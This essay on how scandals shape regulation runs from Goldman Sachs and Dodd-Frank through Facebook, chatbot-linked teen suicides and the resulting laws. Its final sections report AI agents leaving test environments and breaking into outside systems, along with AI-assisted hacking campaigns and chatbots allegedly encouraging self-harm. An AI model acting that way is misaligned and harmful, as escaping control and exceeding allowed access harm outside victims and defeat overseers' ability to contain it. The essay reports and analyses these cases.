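Politicians who would defend an unlucky company are often reluctant to defend one that lied, but this depends on the issue. In 2015 Inside Climate News reported that Exxon's scientists had been forecasting global warming accurately since the late 1970s, while the company's lobbying claimed that the science was uncertain. When Culpepper and Lee showed people this story years later, British, French and German readers and American Democrats wanted more climate regulation, but American Republicans did not. Culpepper thinks this is because climate change had become an issue on which Americans follow their party. He told Kempf that left-wing and right-wing media cover few subjects in much the same way, that corporate scandals are one of them, and that Exxon was an exception.

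### Goldman Sachs and the filibuster

In December 2009 the House of Representatives passed a bill to regulate finance more strictly, without a single Republican vote. The Senate's version was heading for a filibuster, and public anger over the bank bailouts had lost much of its focus. Carl Levin, a Democrat from Michigan, chaired a Senate subcommittee that could subpoena documents. He wanted to show the public a conflict of interest that few people understood, in which a bank sells clients an investment while betting that similar investments will fail.

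Culpepper says that Goldman Sachs gave Levin about two million emails, assuming nobody would get through them, but Levin's staff did. Some of the emails concerned Timberwolf, a bundle of securities tied to risky mortgages. The bank kept selling it after a senior executive had called it a "shitty deal". At the hearing on 27 April 2010, Levin asked Goldman's chief financial officer, David Viniar, how he felt about that phrase. Viniar replied that it was unfortunate to have it in an email.

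Goldman made a serious argument that, as a market-maker, it had no duty to share its own view of the market with its clients, who were professional investors able to judge the risks for themselves. But few viewers were likely to follow that argument after hearing the email.

Culpepper says that Republican opposition crumbled within days of the hearing. The voting record supports part of this. The bill's supporters needed 60 votes to begin debate. They got 57 on 26 April, 57 again on the day of the hearing and 56 on 28 April, each time with no Republican votes. That evening the Republicans let the debate begin.

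Several other things had happened by then:

- On 16 April the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, sued Goldman for fraud over a different mortgage deal, partly on the strength of internal emails.
- On 21 April Charles Grassley of Iowa became the first Republican senator to vote for part of the reform, a set of rules on derivatives, in committee.
- Richard Shelby, the Republicans' chief negotiator, said on 28 April that he had received assurances about preventing future bailouts.
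- Democrats were threatening to keep the Senate in session all night.

Grassley voted six days before the hearing, so the hearing cannot have caused his vote, though the SEC's lawsuit might have. The lawsuit and the hearing concerned the same bank and came eleven days apart, so their effects are almost impossible to separate. Levin had released some of the emails on 24 April, so senators had seen them before they cast any of the three votes.

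The Republicans had stopped blocking the debate, but most of them still opposed the bill. On 20 May exactly 60 senators voted to end debate, including three Republicans from Maine and Massachusetts. The bill passed by 59 to 39, with 37 of the 41 Republicans against it. Negotiators later dropped a $19 billion charge on large financial firms to keep the vote of Scott Brown of Massachusetts on the final text. The emails probably shortened the filibuster by making delay look like a favour to Goldman. The bill might well have passed without them, since the financial crisis was recent and the Democrats needed only one or two Republican votes.

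The hearing's influence on the contents of the law is easier to see. President Obama had proposed in January 2010 to stop banks from trading on their own account, and Culpepper credits the scandal with making this part of the bill much tougher. Levin also helped add a ban on creating a security out of mortgages or other loans and then betting against it, which is close to what he had accused Goldman of doing. Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act on 21 July, six days after Goldman agreed to pay $550 million to settle the SEC's lawsuit.

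### Coffee's regulatory cycle and the fate of Dodd-Frank

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, predicted in 2012 that the financial industry would recover much of what it had lost. His paper *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* described a "regulatory sine curve", in which oversight tightens after a crash and loosens as memories of the crash fade.

Coffee started from Olson's theory, with investors as the diffuse public and the large banks as the concentrated interest. A crash hurts so many people at once that political entrepreneurs can put together a majority, and within months Congress passes laws it had refused to pass for years. But a law like Dodd-Frank requires regulators to write hundreds of detailed rules, which takes years. Meanwhile, markets recover and almost nobody outside the industry follows the work. The banks can then seek delays, exemptions and smaller budgets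 for the agencies, and oversight weakens until the next crash.

Coffee was answering scholars such as Roberta Romano of Yale, who argued that laws written in a panic tend to be bad and that Congress should make them expire unless it votes to renew them. He agreed that such laws are often crude, but objected that Congress would not write better ones in calm times because the industry would block any law at all. An expiry date would also suit the banks, since it would probably come when voters were paying attention to something else.

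Much of what followed fits his prediction. In December 2014 Congress repealed one of the derivatives rules through a clause in a spending bill. The *New York Times* had earlier found that Citigroup lobbyists had drafted most of the clause's wording. The SEC did not adopt the rule implementing Levin's ban on betting against one's own securities until November 2023, more than thirteen years after the hearing.

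Dodd-Frank exempted small community banks from many of its requirements from the outset, which Culpepper says was the only way to get it through Congress. It applied stricter standards to banks with more than $50 billion in assets. In 2018, in the largest change to the law, Congress raised that threshold to $250 billion, with votes from both parties, and let the Federal Reserve decide how to treat banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion.

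Silicon Valley Bank, whose chief executive had lobbied for a higher threshold, had about $57 billion in assets at the end of 2018 and more than $200 billion four years later. In March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion in a day, and the bank failed. The Federal Reserve's own review first blamed the bank's managers, who had left it exposed to rising interest rates. It also found that the 2018 law, and the Federal Reserve's lenient way of applying it, had weakened supervision. Stricter rules might not have saved the bank, but they would have made it hold more assets it could sell quickly.

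Congress passed no major law after the bank failed, though new restrictions might have been expected under Coffee's theory. The government had guaranteed every deposit, so no customer lost savings, much as BP's $20 billion fund had left few unpaid shrimpers to campaign for a higher liability limit. In July 2023 regulators proposed that large banks hold more capital, but they retreated after the banks campaigned against the change. Coffee did write that it takes a catastrophe to overcome the financial industry, and by that standard the bank's collapse was too small. Rules have also loosened more slowly than a symmetrical curve would suggest. Most of Dodd-Frank is still law sixteen years later, including a weaker version of its limits on banks' own trading.

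### Cambridge Analytica and the privacy laws

In March 2018 Christopher Wylie, a former employee of the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica, told newspapers how the firm had obtained data from Facebook. About 270,000 people had installed a personality quiz app, and Facebook's rules at the time let the app also collect data on their friends. The app gathered data from roughly 87 million profiles, and the firm used the data to target political advertisements before the 2016 election.

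Facebook had known since 2015 and had not told the users. The *Guardian* had reported much of the story that December, with little effect, just as early reports about thalidomide had changed nothing in Washington. By 2018 the story had a witness, Wylie, and also involved President Trump's campaign. The advertisements probably changed few votes, so the scandal was mainly about how the companies had behaved.

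California acted first because Alastair Mactaggart, a wealthy property developer, was already collecting signatures to put a privacy law on the November 2018 ballot. Facebook had given $200,000 to a committee opposing the initiative, but in April it announced that it would stop funding the opposition. Culpepper explains that legislators then assumed the initiative would win. Both they and the technology companies preferred a law passed by the legislature, because the legislature could amend it more easily than one passed by voters. In June the legislature passed a privacy law with no votes against it, and Mactaggart withdrew his initiative.

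The law gave Californians the right to see the data a company held on them, have it deleted and forbid its sale. Companies began trying to weaken it almost immediately. Mactaggart responded with a second initiative, more than 50 pages long, which addressed Coffee's problem by allowing legislators to strengthen the law but not weaken it. About 56 per cent of voters approved the initiative in 2020.

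The companies turned to other states. According to Culpepper, Amazon drafted a milder privacy bill and gave it to a Virginia legislator, who introduced it. Twenty states now have privacy laws. California's is the strictest, and Utah's and Iowa's are the weakest. Culpepper thinks the companies wanted to stop California's law from becoming the national standard, as its car emissions rules had.

An earlier leak had more effect in the European Union than in the United States, partly because the European Parliament was already considering a data protection law in 2013. Culpepper says that Google had more lobbyists working on the bill than the European Commission had staff. Amendments were filling it with loopholes. That June Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, released documents on how American technology companies shared users' data with the agency. The public was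 angry while the bill was still unfinished, and the result was the General Data Protection Regulation, which many countries have since copied. The Obama administration had no bill ready, and the scandal involved one of its own agencies. By the time the administration published a proposal, consultation with the companies had weakened the text so much that neither they nor privacy campaigners wanted it.

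Culpepper also credits the Cambridge Analytica scandal with helping Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, to win two larger laws. The Digital Services Act makes very large platforms assess and reduce the risks they pose to users and submit to outside audits, with fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Digital Markets Act restricts how the largest companies treat businesses that depend on them. The connection with the scandal looks loose, particularly for the second law. The Commission proposed both in December 2020, almost three years after Wylie's account, and the Digital Markets Act grew mainly out of competition cases against companies such as Google. It probably also helped that most of the companies affected were American, so few European politicians had to worry about jobs at home, unlike the senators from Louisiana and Alaska in 2010.

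Congress questioned Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, for two days in April 2018 and then passed no privacy law. Its members had many competing bills and did not agree on any of them. When a House committee approved a national privacy law in 2022, California politicians objected that it would preempt their state's stricter one, and the full House never voted on it. The federal government's main response was the Federal Trade Commission's $5 billion settlement with Facebook in 2019.

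### The Haugen documents and the Kids Online Safety Act

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal research before she left the company in 2021. The *Wall Street Journal* began publishing stories based on them that September. One slide about Instagram read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

The slide was less conclusive than it sounded. Facebook pointed out that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues, and that girls with most of the other problems in the survey were more likely to say Instagram helped than that it hurt. The research relied on teenagers' self-reports, which cannot establish that Instagram caused their distress. Still, the company had studied the question, received a worrying answer and kept it private.

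Senators of both parties praised Haugen when she testified in October 2021. Facebook had already suspended its plan for a version of Instagram for younger children. In February 2022, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act. Its central provision, a duty of care, would require platforms to take reasonable steps, when designing their features, to prevent harms to minors such as eating disorders and compulsive use.

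The Senate passed the bill by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. The technology companies lobbied against it. Civil liberties groups also opposed it because they feared that platforms would protect themselves by removing lawful material on subjects such as sexuality, and some Republican leaders in the House had a similar concern. This made opposition easier to defend than it had been for Goldman's allies, because a representative could oppose the duty of care on free speech grounds without mentioning Facebook.

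In June 2026 the House passed its own package by 267 votes to 117. It left out the duty of care, which senators considered essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). Blumenthal had already called the House version "dead in the Senate" (MediaPost, 2026, *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill*). A Senate committee approved the Senate's bill unanimously on 5 August, but the two chambers still had to settle their differences (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). Nearly five years after Haugen's testimony, the duty of care had overwhelming support in the Senate but was still not law. Further leaks, including one in 2025 of Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, had not ended the deadlock.

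### The trials of 2026

Haugen's documents had more effect in the courts. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, articles based on the documents led a bipartisan group of state attorneys general to investigate. In 2023, dozens of states sued Facebook's parent company, by then called Meta. Thousands of families and school districts also sued Meta and other platforms. Section 230, a federal law, protects platforms from most claims over what their users post, so the plaintiffs challenged the design of the products instead, including autoplay and endless scrolling.

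The collective action problem is easier to overcome in court than in a legislature. Lawyers and attorneys general can sue without getting a bill past the House leadership, and they have their own reasons to do so. A lawyer who takes a share of the damages has a financial reason to spend years on a case that will benefit other people, and an elected attorney general can win money for the state and credit with voters.

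| Case | Main claim | Outcome by early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A young woman against Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | Negligent design and failure to warn | Verdict of $6 million; Meta appealed |
| New Mexico against Meta, on child safety | Concealing risks to children | $375 million in penalties, $567 million more to address harms, and court-ordered changes |
| States against Meta, Oakland | Addictive design, deception and collecting young children's data | Settlement of up to about $18 billion, with changes to both platforms |
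| New Mexico against Meta, on Cambridge Analytica | Misleading the public about privacy and moderation | $25 billion penalty; Meta said it would appeal |
| Two teenagers against four companies, Los Angeles | Addictive design | All four companies settled |

The first Los Angeles plaintiff, a 20-year-old known as Kaley, started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that her lawyers showed the jury internal documents in which Zuckerberg and other executives discussed how to attract children and teenagers and keep them on Meta's platforms. According to one from 2018, the company had to bring teenagers in as "tweens" to win them over, although Instagram's minimum age was 13. The companies replied that social media could not be blamed for complex mental health problems, and Google added that YouTube was a streaming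 service rather than a social network.

*Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*, by Huamani and Ortutay, reports that after more than 40 hours of deliberation, jurors found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in causing harm. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) gives the award as $3 million in compensation, plus punitive damages of $2.1 million from Meta and $900,000 from YouTube. The jury applied a duty of care under ordinary state law while Congress was still arguing about whether to create one. A photograph in Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) shows Zuckerberg in the Capitol the day after the verdict, there to meet the Senate majority leader.

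The verdict does not settle whether social media harms adolescents in general. A 2023 review by the US National Academies concluded that the evidence did not show social media changing adolescents' health across the population. A jury decides about one person, and can consider what the company believed. Court filings unsealed in November 2025 described a 2020 Meta study in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and later said the study's method was flawed.

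The trial of the states' case opened in Oakland on 18 August. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company had consistently put profit ahead of safety. The states and Meta announced a settlement on 26 August, after the head of Instagram had begun his testimony and before Zuckerberg had given any. It eventually covered 48 states, and the federal judge approved it the same day. California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) sets out the main terms for users under 18:

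- a limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift;
- no notifications at night or during school hours;
- no counts of likes and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery; and
- an independent auditor who can take concerns directly to the attorneys general.

These terms bind Meta more tightly than a general duty of care would, but they don't apply to other companies. If rival platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour. According to the Daily Journal, the judge doubted whether that would happen and asked what the rules would do for teenagers whose parents could not or would not supervise them. Florida refused to sign because its attorney general thought the deal too weak. The deal's $17 billion over ten years comes to $1.7 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue.

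New Mexico also stayed out of the settlement, which released Meta from further claims by the other states over Cambridge Analytica. In September a jury there found more than 43 million violations of the state's consumer law. According to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026), the jury accepted that some of Facebook's statements had deceived everyone in the state, and it counted 2.1 million violations for each statement. Vanian's *Meta ordered to pay $25 billion penalty in New Mexico* (2026) reports that the penalty came to $219.5 billion at the legal maximum of $5,000 per violation, and was reduced to $25 billion. Meta objected that the jury had not found that any New Mexican heard the statements or suffered from them. An appeal court may well cut the penalty again, but the case shows that a company whose public statements differ from what it knows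 privately can face a very large penalty even eight years after a scandal.

Settlements also limit what the public learns. Two teenagers' cases were due to go before a Los Angeles jury in the autumn. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that Meta settled the second two days after jury selection began. Snap, the last defendant, settled in early November, so no jury heard the evidence.

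Companies can also leave less to disclose by not studying whether their products harm children. Two former Meta researchers told a Senate hearing in September 2025 that after Haugen's disclosures the company's lawyers began to screen and sometimes block research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied this. Communications with lawyers are generally privileged, which exempts them from disclosure in court, and Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge in Oakland raised concerns about how Meta was handling that privilege.

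## Teenage deaths linked to chatbots and the laws that followed

Legislators took years to act on children's use of social media, but they moved faster on AI chatbots. Less than a year after the first widely reported lawsuit over a teenager's death, California regulated companion chatbots, which imitate a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Few victims were known, and most of the publicity concerned two boys, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine.

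### The Setzer and Raine lawsuits

Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had been spending several hours a day with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play characters. According to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*, the chatbot told him to "come home" in their last conversation. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, which had hired the founders and licensed their technology. She alleged that the company had designed its chatbots to pass for real people and keep children talking, and that one had drawn her son into a sexual relationship and failed to tell him to seek help.

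Character.AI denied responsibility and argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output as speech. Google said it had not designed or run the service. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead, saying she was not prepared at that stage to treat the output as speech. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to her son's death.

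Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it. His parents, Matthew and Maria, found the conversations after his death and sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, discussed methods and discouraged him from telling his family. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, under which the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful. The parents also say OpenAI could have cut off such conversations, because it already blocked requests for copyrighted material.

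OpenAI responded in November 2025 that Raine had broken its terms of use, which required a parent's consent and prohibited bypassing its safeguards. It said that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

It is hard to establish what a chatbot contributed to a death. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some people in a group that large will die by suicide whatever a chatbot tells them, and a chatbot may persuade others to get help, so a list of deaths cannot show the overall effect. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) quotes Andrew Strait of Britain's AI Security Institute, who thinks the evidence will be harder to gather than it was for social media because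 the conversations are private. A jury's task is easier because it judges only one set of conversations, which the family may be able to produce in full.

The Raines' case is now part of a much larger group of lawsuits. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that in January a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT so that one court could handle their shared evidence and legal questions. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that there were about two dozen by July, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50. The court was still approving the plaintiffs' legal team in August, and the litigation could last for years.

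State attorneys general have also sued OpenAI, first Florida's in June 2026 and then those of eight more states on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight mainly accuse the company of telling parents and others that its products were safe when it had reason to know otherwise. This accusation is close to the deception claim that the states had just settled with Meta, and it does not require proof that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

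### Meta's chatbot rules

Twelve days before the Raines sued, Reuters published details of an internal Meta document, more than 200 pages long, on what the company's chatbots could say. Legal, policy and engineering staff had approved it. One rule allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and called such passages erroneous, but removed them only after Reuters asked about them.

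As with the Facebook disclosures of 2021, the company could hardly claim the behaviour was an unforeseen fault, because its staff had permitted it in writing.

Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri who chairs a Senate subcommittee on crime, opened an inquiry the next day and demanded drafts of the rules. In the same month 44 attorneys general warned AI companies that they would be held accountable for harm to children. The Federal Trade Commission then ordered seven companies to explain how they tested companion chatbots. On 16 September Hawley's subcommittee heard testimony from Garcia, Matthew Raine and another parent. Meta's document and the Raine lawsuit had become public in the previous five weeks, so senators could hear about the harm and the company's conduct together.

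### What the companies changed before they had to

The companies restricted teenagers' use of chatbots before any law made them do so:

- Character.AI announced new safety features on the day Garcia sued. In November 2025 it stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots.
- OpenAI published a list of planned safeguards on the day the Raines sued. It introduced parental controls a month later and then began estimating users' ages, so that it could restrict those who seemed to be minors.
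- Meta retrained its chatbots in August 2025 to avoid romance and self-harm with teenagers. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters.

Character.AI's age limit was stricter than anything California required, and the company announced it the day after senators introduced a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors. Fear of lawsuits and legislation can therefore change a product faster than a statute can. But the companies chose these limits themselves and can relax them, and competitors don't have to adopt them.

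### California's two bills

Steve Padilla, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 243 in January 2025, after Garcia's lawsuit but months before Raine's death. The bill was already pending when public attention peaked in August. Garcia campaigned for it, and technology trade groups opposed its early versions.

Legislators weakened the bill as it went through. They took out a ban on rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, a technique that slot machines use to keep people playing. They also dropped a duty to report how often chatbots raised the subject of suicide themselves. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and California's paediatricians withdrew their support because of the late amendments. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 13 October 2025, and most of it took effect in January. The operator of a companion chatbot must:

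- tell users that it is an AI if they could reasonably mistake it for a person;
- publish and follow a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service;
- remind users it knows to be minors, every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
- take reasonable steps to keep sexually explicit material from those users; and
- report each year, from July 2027, on its referrals to crisis services.

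People harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law does not require companies to check users' ages, so a company that does not know a user is 14 has far fewer obligations to that user.

The same day, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan that Common Sense Media had sponsored. An early version would have set up a state board to classify children's AI products by risk, but legislators removed that provision. The final text barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating, or of engaging in sexual conversation. Technology companies and their coalitions spent at least $2.5 million in the first half of the session lobbying against this and other measures, according to the campaign group Tech Oversight California.

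Newsom wrote that AB 1064 might unintentionally ban minors from using these products. He was probably right about its effect, since no developer can show that a language model is incapable of producing a certain kind of reply. But drug companies have to meet a similar burden of proof before they can sell a drug. SB 243 lets a company sell first but requires it to have a procedure for when things go wrong.

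Common Sense Media responded with a ballot initiative, as Alastair Mactaggart had done on privacy. OpenAI filed a competing initiative, and in January 2026 the two agreed on a joint proposal.

### The GUARD Act and its competitors

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic sponsor of the Kids Online Safety Act, introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for everyone under 18, require companies to verify users' ages, and make it a crime to offer minors chatbots that solicit sexual conduct from them. More than 60 child safety, parent and watchdog groups supported it, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026).

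The industry and civil liberties groups opposed the bill. NetChoice (2026), a technology trade association, told senators that the bill was unconstitutional and that repeated identity checks would endanger everyone's privacy. The digital rights group EFF objected that the bill's original definition could have covered nearly every chatbot or AI search tool. The sponsors narrowed it to systems that simulate emotional relationships or maintain a persistent character. They also allowed more ways of verifying age, but kept the ban and raised the maximum penalty from $100,000 to $250,000 per violation. EFF still opposes the bill, partly because parents could not exempt a child, such as an isolated teenager who uses a chatbot to practise talking to people.

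On 30 April 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act by 22 votes to 0 while bereaved parents watched. Hawley told Fox News, in *Hawley champions GUARD Act*, that the industry had lobbied loudly until the last minute. There was less agreement than the unanimous vote suggested. Two days earlier Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, had introduced a milder bill, the CHATBOT Act, with the Democrat Brian Schatz. Mitchell (2026), in *Hawley’s AI Chatbot Bill Expected to Pass Committee*, reports that OpenAI called the CHATBOT Act a strong step and compared it to the company's joint proposal with Common Sense Media.

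| | GUARD Act | CHATBOT Act | KIDS Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule on chatbots | No AI companions for under-18s | Family accounts that let parents read chats and set time limits | Parental controls |
| Age verification | Required | Not required | Not explicitly required |
| State laws | States may be stricter | Overrides conflicting laws, but states may protect under-13s | States may be stricter |
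| Progress | Approved by a Senate committee, April 2026 | Introduced in the Senate, April 2026 | Passed by the House, June 2026 |

The parents tried to stop the milder bill from displacing the GUARD Act. In a letter reported in Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026), the Raines, Garcia and another mother criticised proposals limited to "the bare minimum safeguards Big Tech is willing to support". The KIDS Act, the House's online safety package, also relies on parents. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports that its sponsors did not agree to let states keep stricter laws until the week before the vote.

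By August, senators had at least four bipartisan bills on children and chatbots, so they could easily support action without agreeing on a law. None of the bills had become law by mid-November. By then, supporters of online safety legislation hoped to pass it through the annual defence bill. Mollenkamp (2026) reports in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that the Senate's version included a measure on a separate subject from chatbots, helping victims of child sexual exploitation sue online platforms.

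States did more. New York already had a law on suicide referrals and disclosure, and Washington and Oregon passed companion chatbot laws in early 2026. Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reports that New York's legislature voted unanimously in June to bar companies from offering companion chatbots to minors, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a paper for a technology policy think tank, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warns that a patchwork of state laws would burden companies without protecting children.

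### Why a few deaths moved legislators

Most adults accept some risk from products they choose to use, but are much less willing to accept it for children. Gill Whitehead, a policy fellow at Oxford, told the conference Bracy covered that society has a "very low tolerance for harm to children". Few politicians wanted to defend a chatbot that had sexual conversations with a 14-year-old, particularly after the Meta document showed that the company had allowed such conversations.

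Unlike the people harmed by coal smoke in Germany, the families could also blame a particular company. Setzer's and Raine's parents knew which product their son had used and had records of his conversations with it, so they didn't have to wait for a whistleblower like Frances Haugen to copy the company's files.

Olson's free-rider problem hardly applies to a parent whose child has died. The Raines and Garcia had far more at stake than an ordinary user, and they were willing to spend months on lawsuits and hearings that would mostly benefit other families. Stories about victims made little difference to public support for regulation in Culpepper and Lee's experiments, but parents may have more influence on a senator who has to vote in front of them.

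Both parties could take up the cause. Hawley is a conservative Republican and Blumenthal a liberal Democrat, and all but one of the eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October are Republicans. Many legislators also regretted how they had handled social media. Duball, in *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*, describes that regret as a reason for acting sooner on chatbots. No state depends on companion chatbots for jobs the way Louisiana depends on oil.

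### Why the laws are narrow

The deaths made it politically risky to defend companion chatbots for children, but not to oppose other rules on AI. Senators were in much the same position in 1962, when they voted for the testing of drugs but left drug prices alone. Hawley called the GUARD Act "very modest" and said its sponsors had sometimes thought they should go further, but a broader bill would probably have lost some of the 22 votes. In September 2026, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus on wider rules, which President Trump opposed.

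Narrow laws also cost the largest companies less. Giving up romantic chatbots for teenagers costs OpenAI, Google or Meta little compared with a limit on the models they sell to businesses and adults, but a small firm that sells only companion chatbots has much more to lose. This may be why OpenAI could endorse some child safety bills while the trade associations fought the strictest ones.

Concern about child safety can even help the industry block wider regulation. In June 2026 the White House was negotiating to pass the Kids Online Safety Act and federal age verification in exchange for preempting state AI laws, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026). Under such a deal, public anger about harm to children could help remove state rules on other dangers.

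SB 243 and the GUARD Act regulate one use of AI, regardless of how capable the underlying model is. A company could obey both and still train a far more capable model without telling the government or testing it for dangerous abilities. California regulates frontier models separately under SB 53, which Newsom signed two weeks before SB 243, but that law came out of an older debate about catastrophic risks. The boys' deaths gave legislators little reason to revisit that debate, because the chatbots involved did not need to be especially capable to do harm.

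## The AI agent breaches of July 2026 and the political response

The laws that followed the chatbot deaths covered one use of AI and mostly did not regulate the most capable models, known as frontier models. Pressure to regulate those models grew in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed incidents of their own.

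The models were working as AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal by taking actions, such as running programs or using websites, without a person approving each step. Nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. Nobody died, and few voters had heard of Hugging Face, but over the next five months members of Congress wrote their strictest AI bills yet.

### Earlier incidents that drew little response

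*What Makes a Warning Shot?* (Digital Spirits, 2026), a newsletter essay from early August, points out that little about the breach was new. The table compares the breach with four earlier incidents from the essay.

| Incident | When | Who started it | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 espionage campaign | Reported November 2025 | A Chinese state hacking group using Claude | Several successful intrusions |
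| Breaches of nine Mexican agencies | December 2025 to February 2026 | An attacker using Claude and ChatGPT | Theft of hundreds of millions of records |
| Claude Mythos Preview's escape | Reported April 2026 | The model, during Anthropic's tests | No known outside victim |
| JadePuffer ransomware | Reported 1 July 2026 | Unknown criminals using an AI agent | Extortion |
| Hugging Face breach | July 2026 | OpenAI's models, during tests | Break-in at another company |

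Anthropic reported that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work in the GTG-1002 campaign, and the story made front pages. Congress held a hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing, and interest had faded by the new year.

The Mexican breaches did far more damage. The attacker broke into the tax and election authorities and stole records on taxpayers, government employees and victims of domestic violence. AI did about three-quarters of the work. But the details came from little-known security firms, and the story got little coverage.

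Anthropic described the Mythos Preview escape deep inside the model's 244-page system card, a document in which a developer reports its tests of a model and the risks they revealed. The model had left its test environment and posted on public web pages without being instructed to.

Washington did take some action in these months. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the government early access to new models. But companies could refuse, and Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the final order allowed 30 days for a review, down from 90 in an earlier version. Politico called the change a victory for the industry.

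### Why July was different

The Mexican breaches exposed far more people, so the amount of damage cannot explain the stronger reaction. The models' independence is not a full explanation either, because Mythos Preview had also acted without instructions three months earlier.

Digital Spirits suggests that presentation mattered. OpenAI and Anthropic told the public that the July incidents were important, whereas nobody with comparable authority had done so for the Mexican breaches or JadePuffer. This is probably part of the explanation, but Anthropic had publicised GTG-1002 prominently too, and that story faded within weeks.

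A better explanation is that the Hugging Face breach had both an outside victim and no criminal or foreign government to take the blame, while the earlier incidents each had only one of these features. Officials could treat GTG-1002 as a Chinese attack and the Mexican breaches as a crime in another country. Mythos Preview's escape was Anthropic's responsibility but harmed nobody officials could name. In July the obvious culprit was OpenAI, which had built the models. State attorneys general wrote that the company had "unleashed" an experimental AI, and they cited reports of internal "red flags" before the breach. Prior warnings make an accident look more like misconduct, as the Goldman emails and the Facebook research had shown.

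Further disclosures also helped by keeping the breaches in the news, as further tanker accidents had done for oil spills after the Exxon Valdez ran aground. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found three cases of its models breaking into outside systems. Meta disclosed another case on 6 August.

Much of the response, however, came only after a second shock in September. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced he was resigning because neither company was acting responsibly. Other researchers publicly put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. The Senate's most active fortnight on AI began that week, two months before the midterm elections. The July breaches made such warnings easier to believe, but nobody can say how much Congress would have done without the warnings.

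### From the Kill Switch Act to the stalled Senate talks

On 23 July Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of any system capable of catastrophic harm, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The sponsors had probably started work on the bill before OpenAI's disclosure, since they introduced it so soon afterwards.
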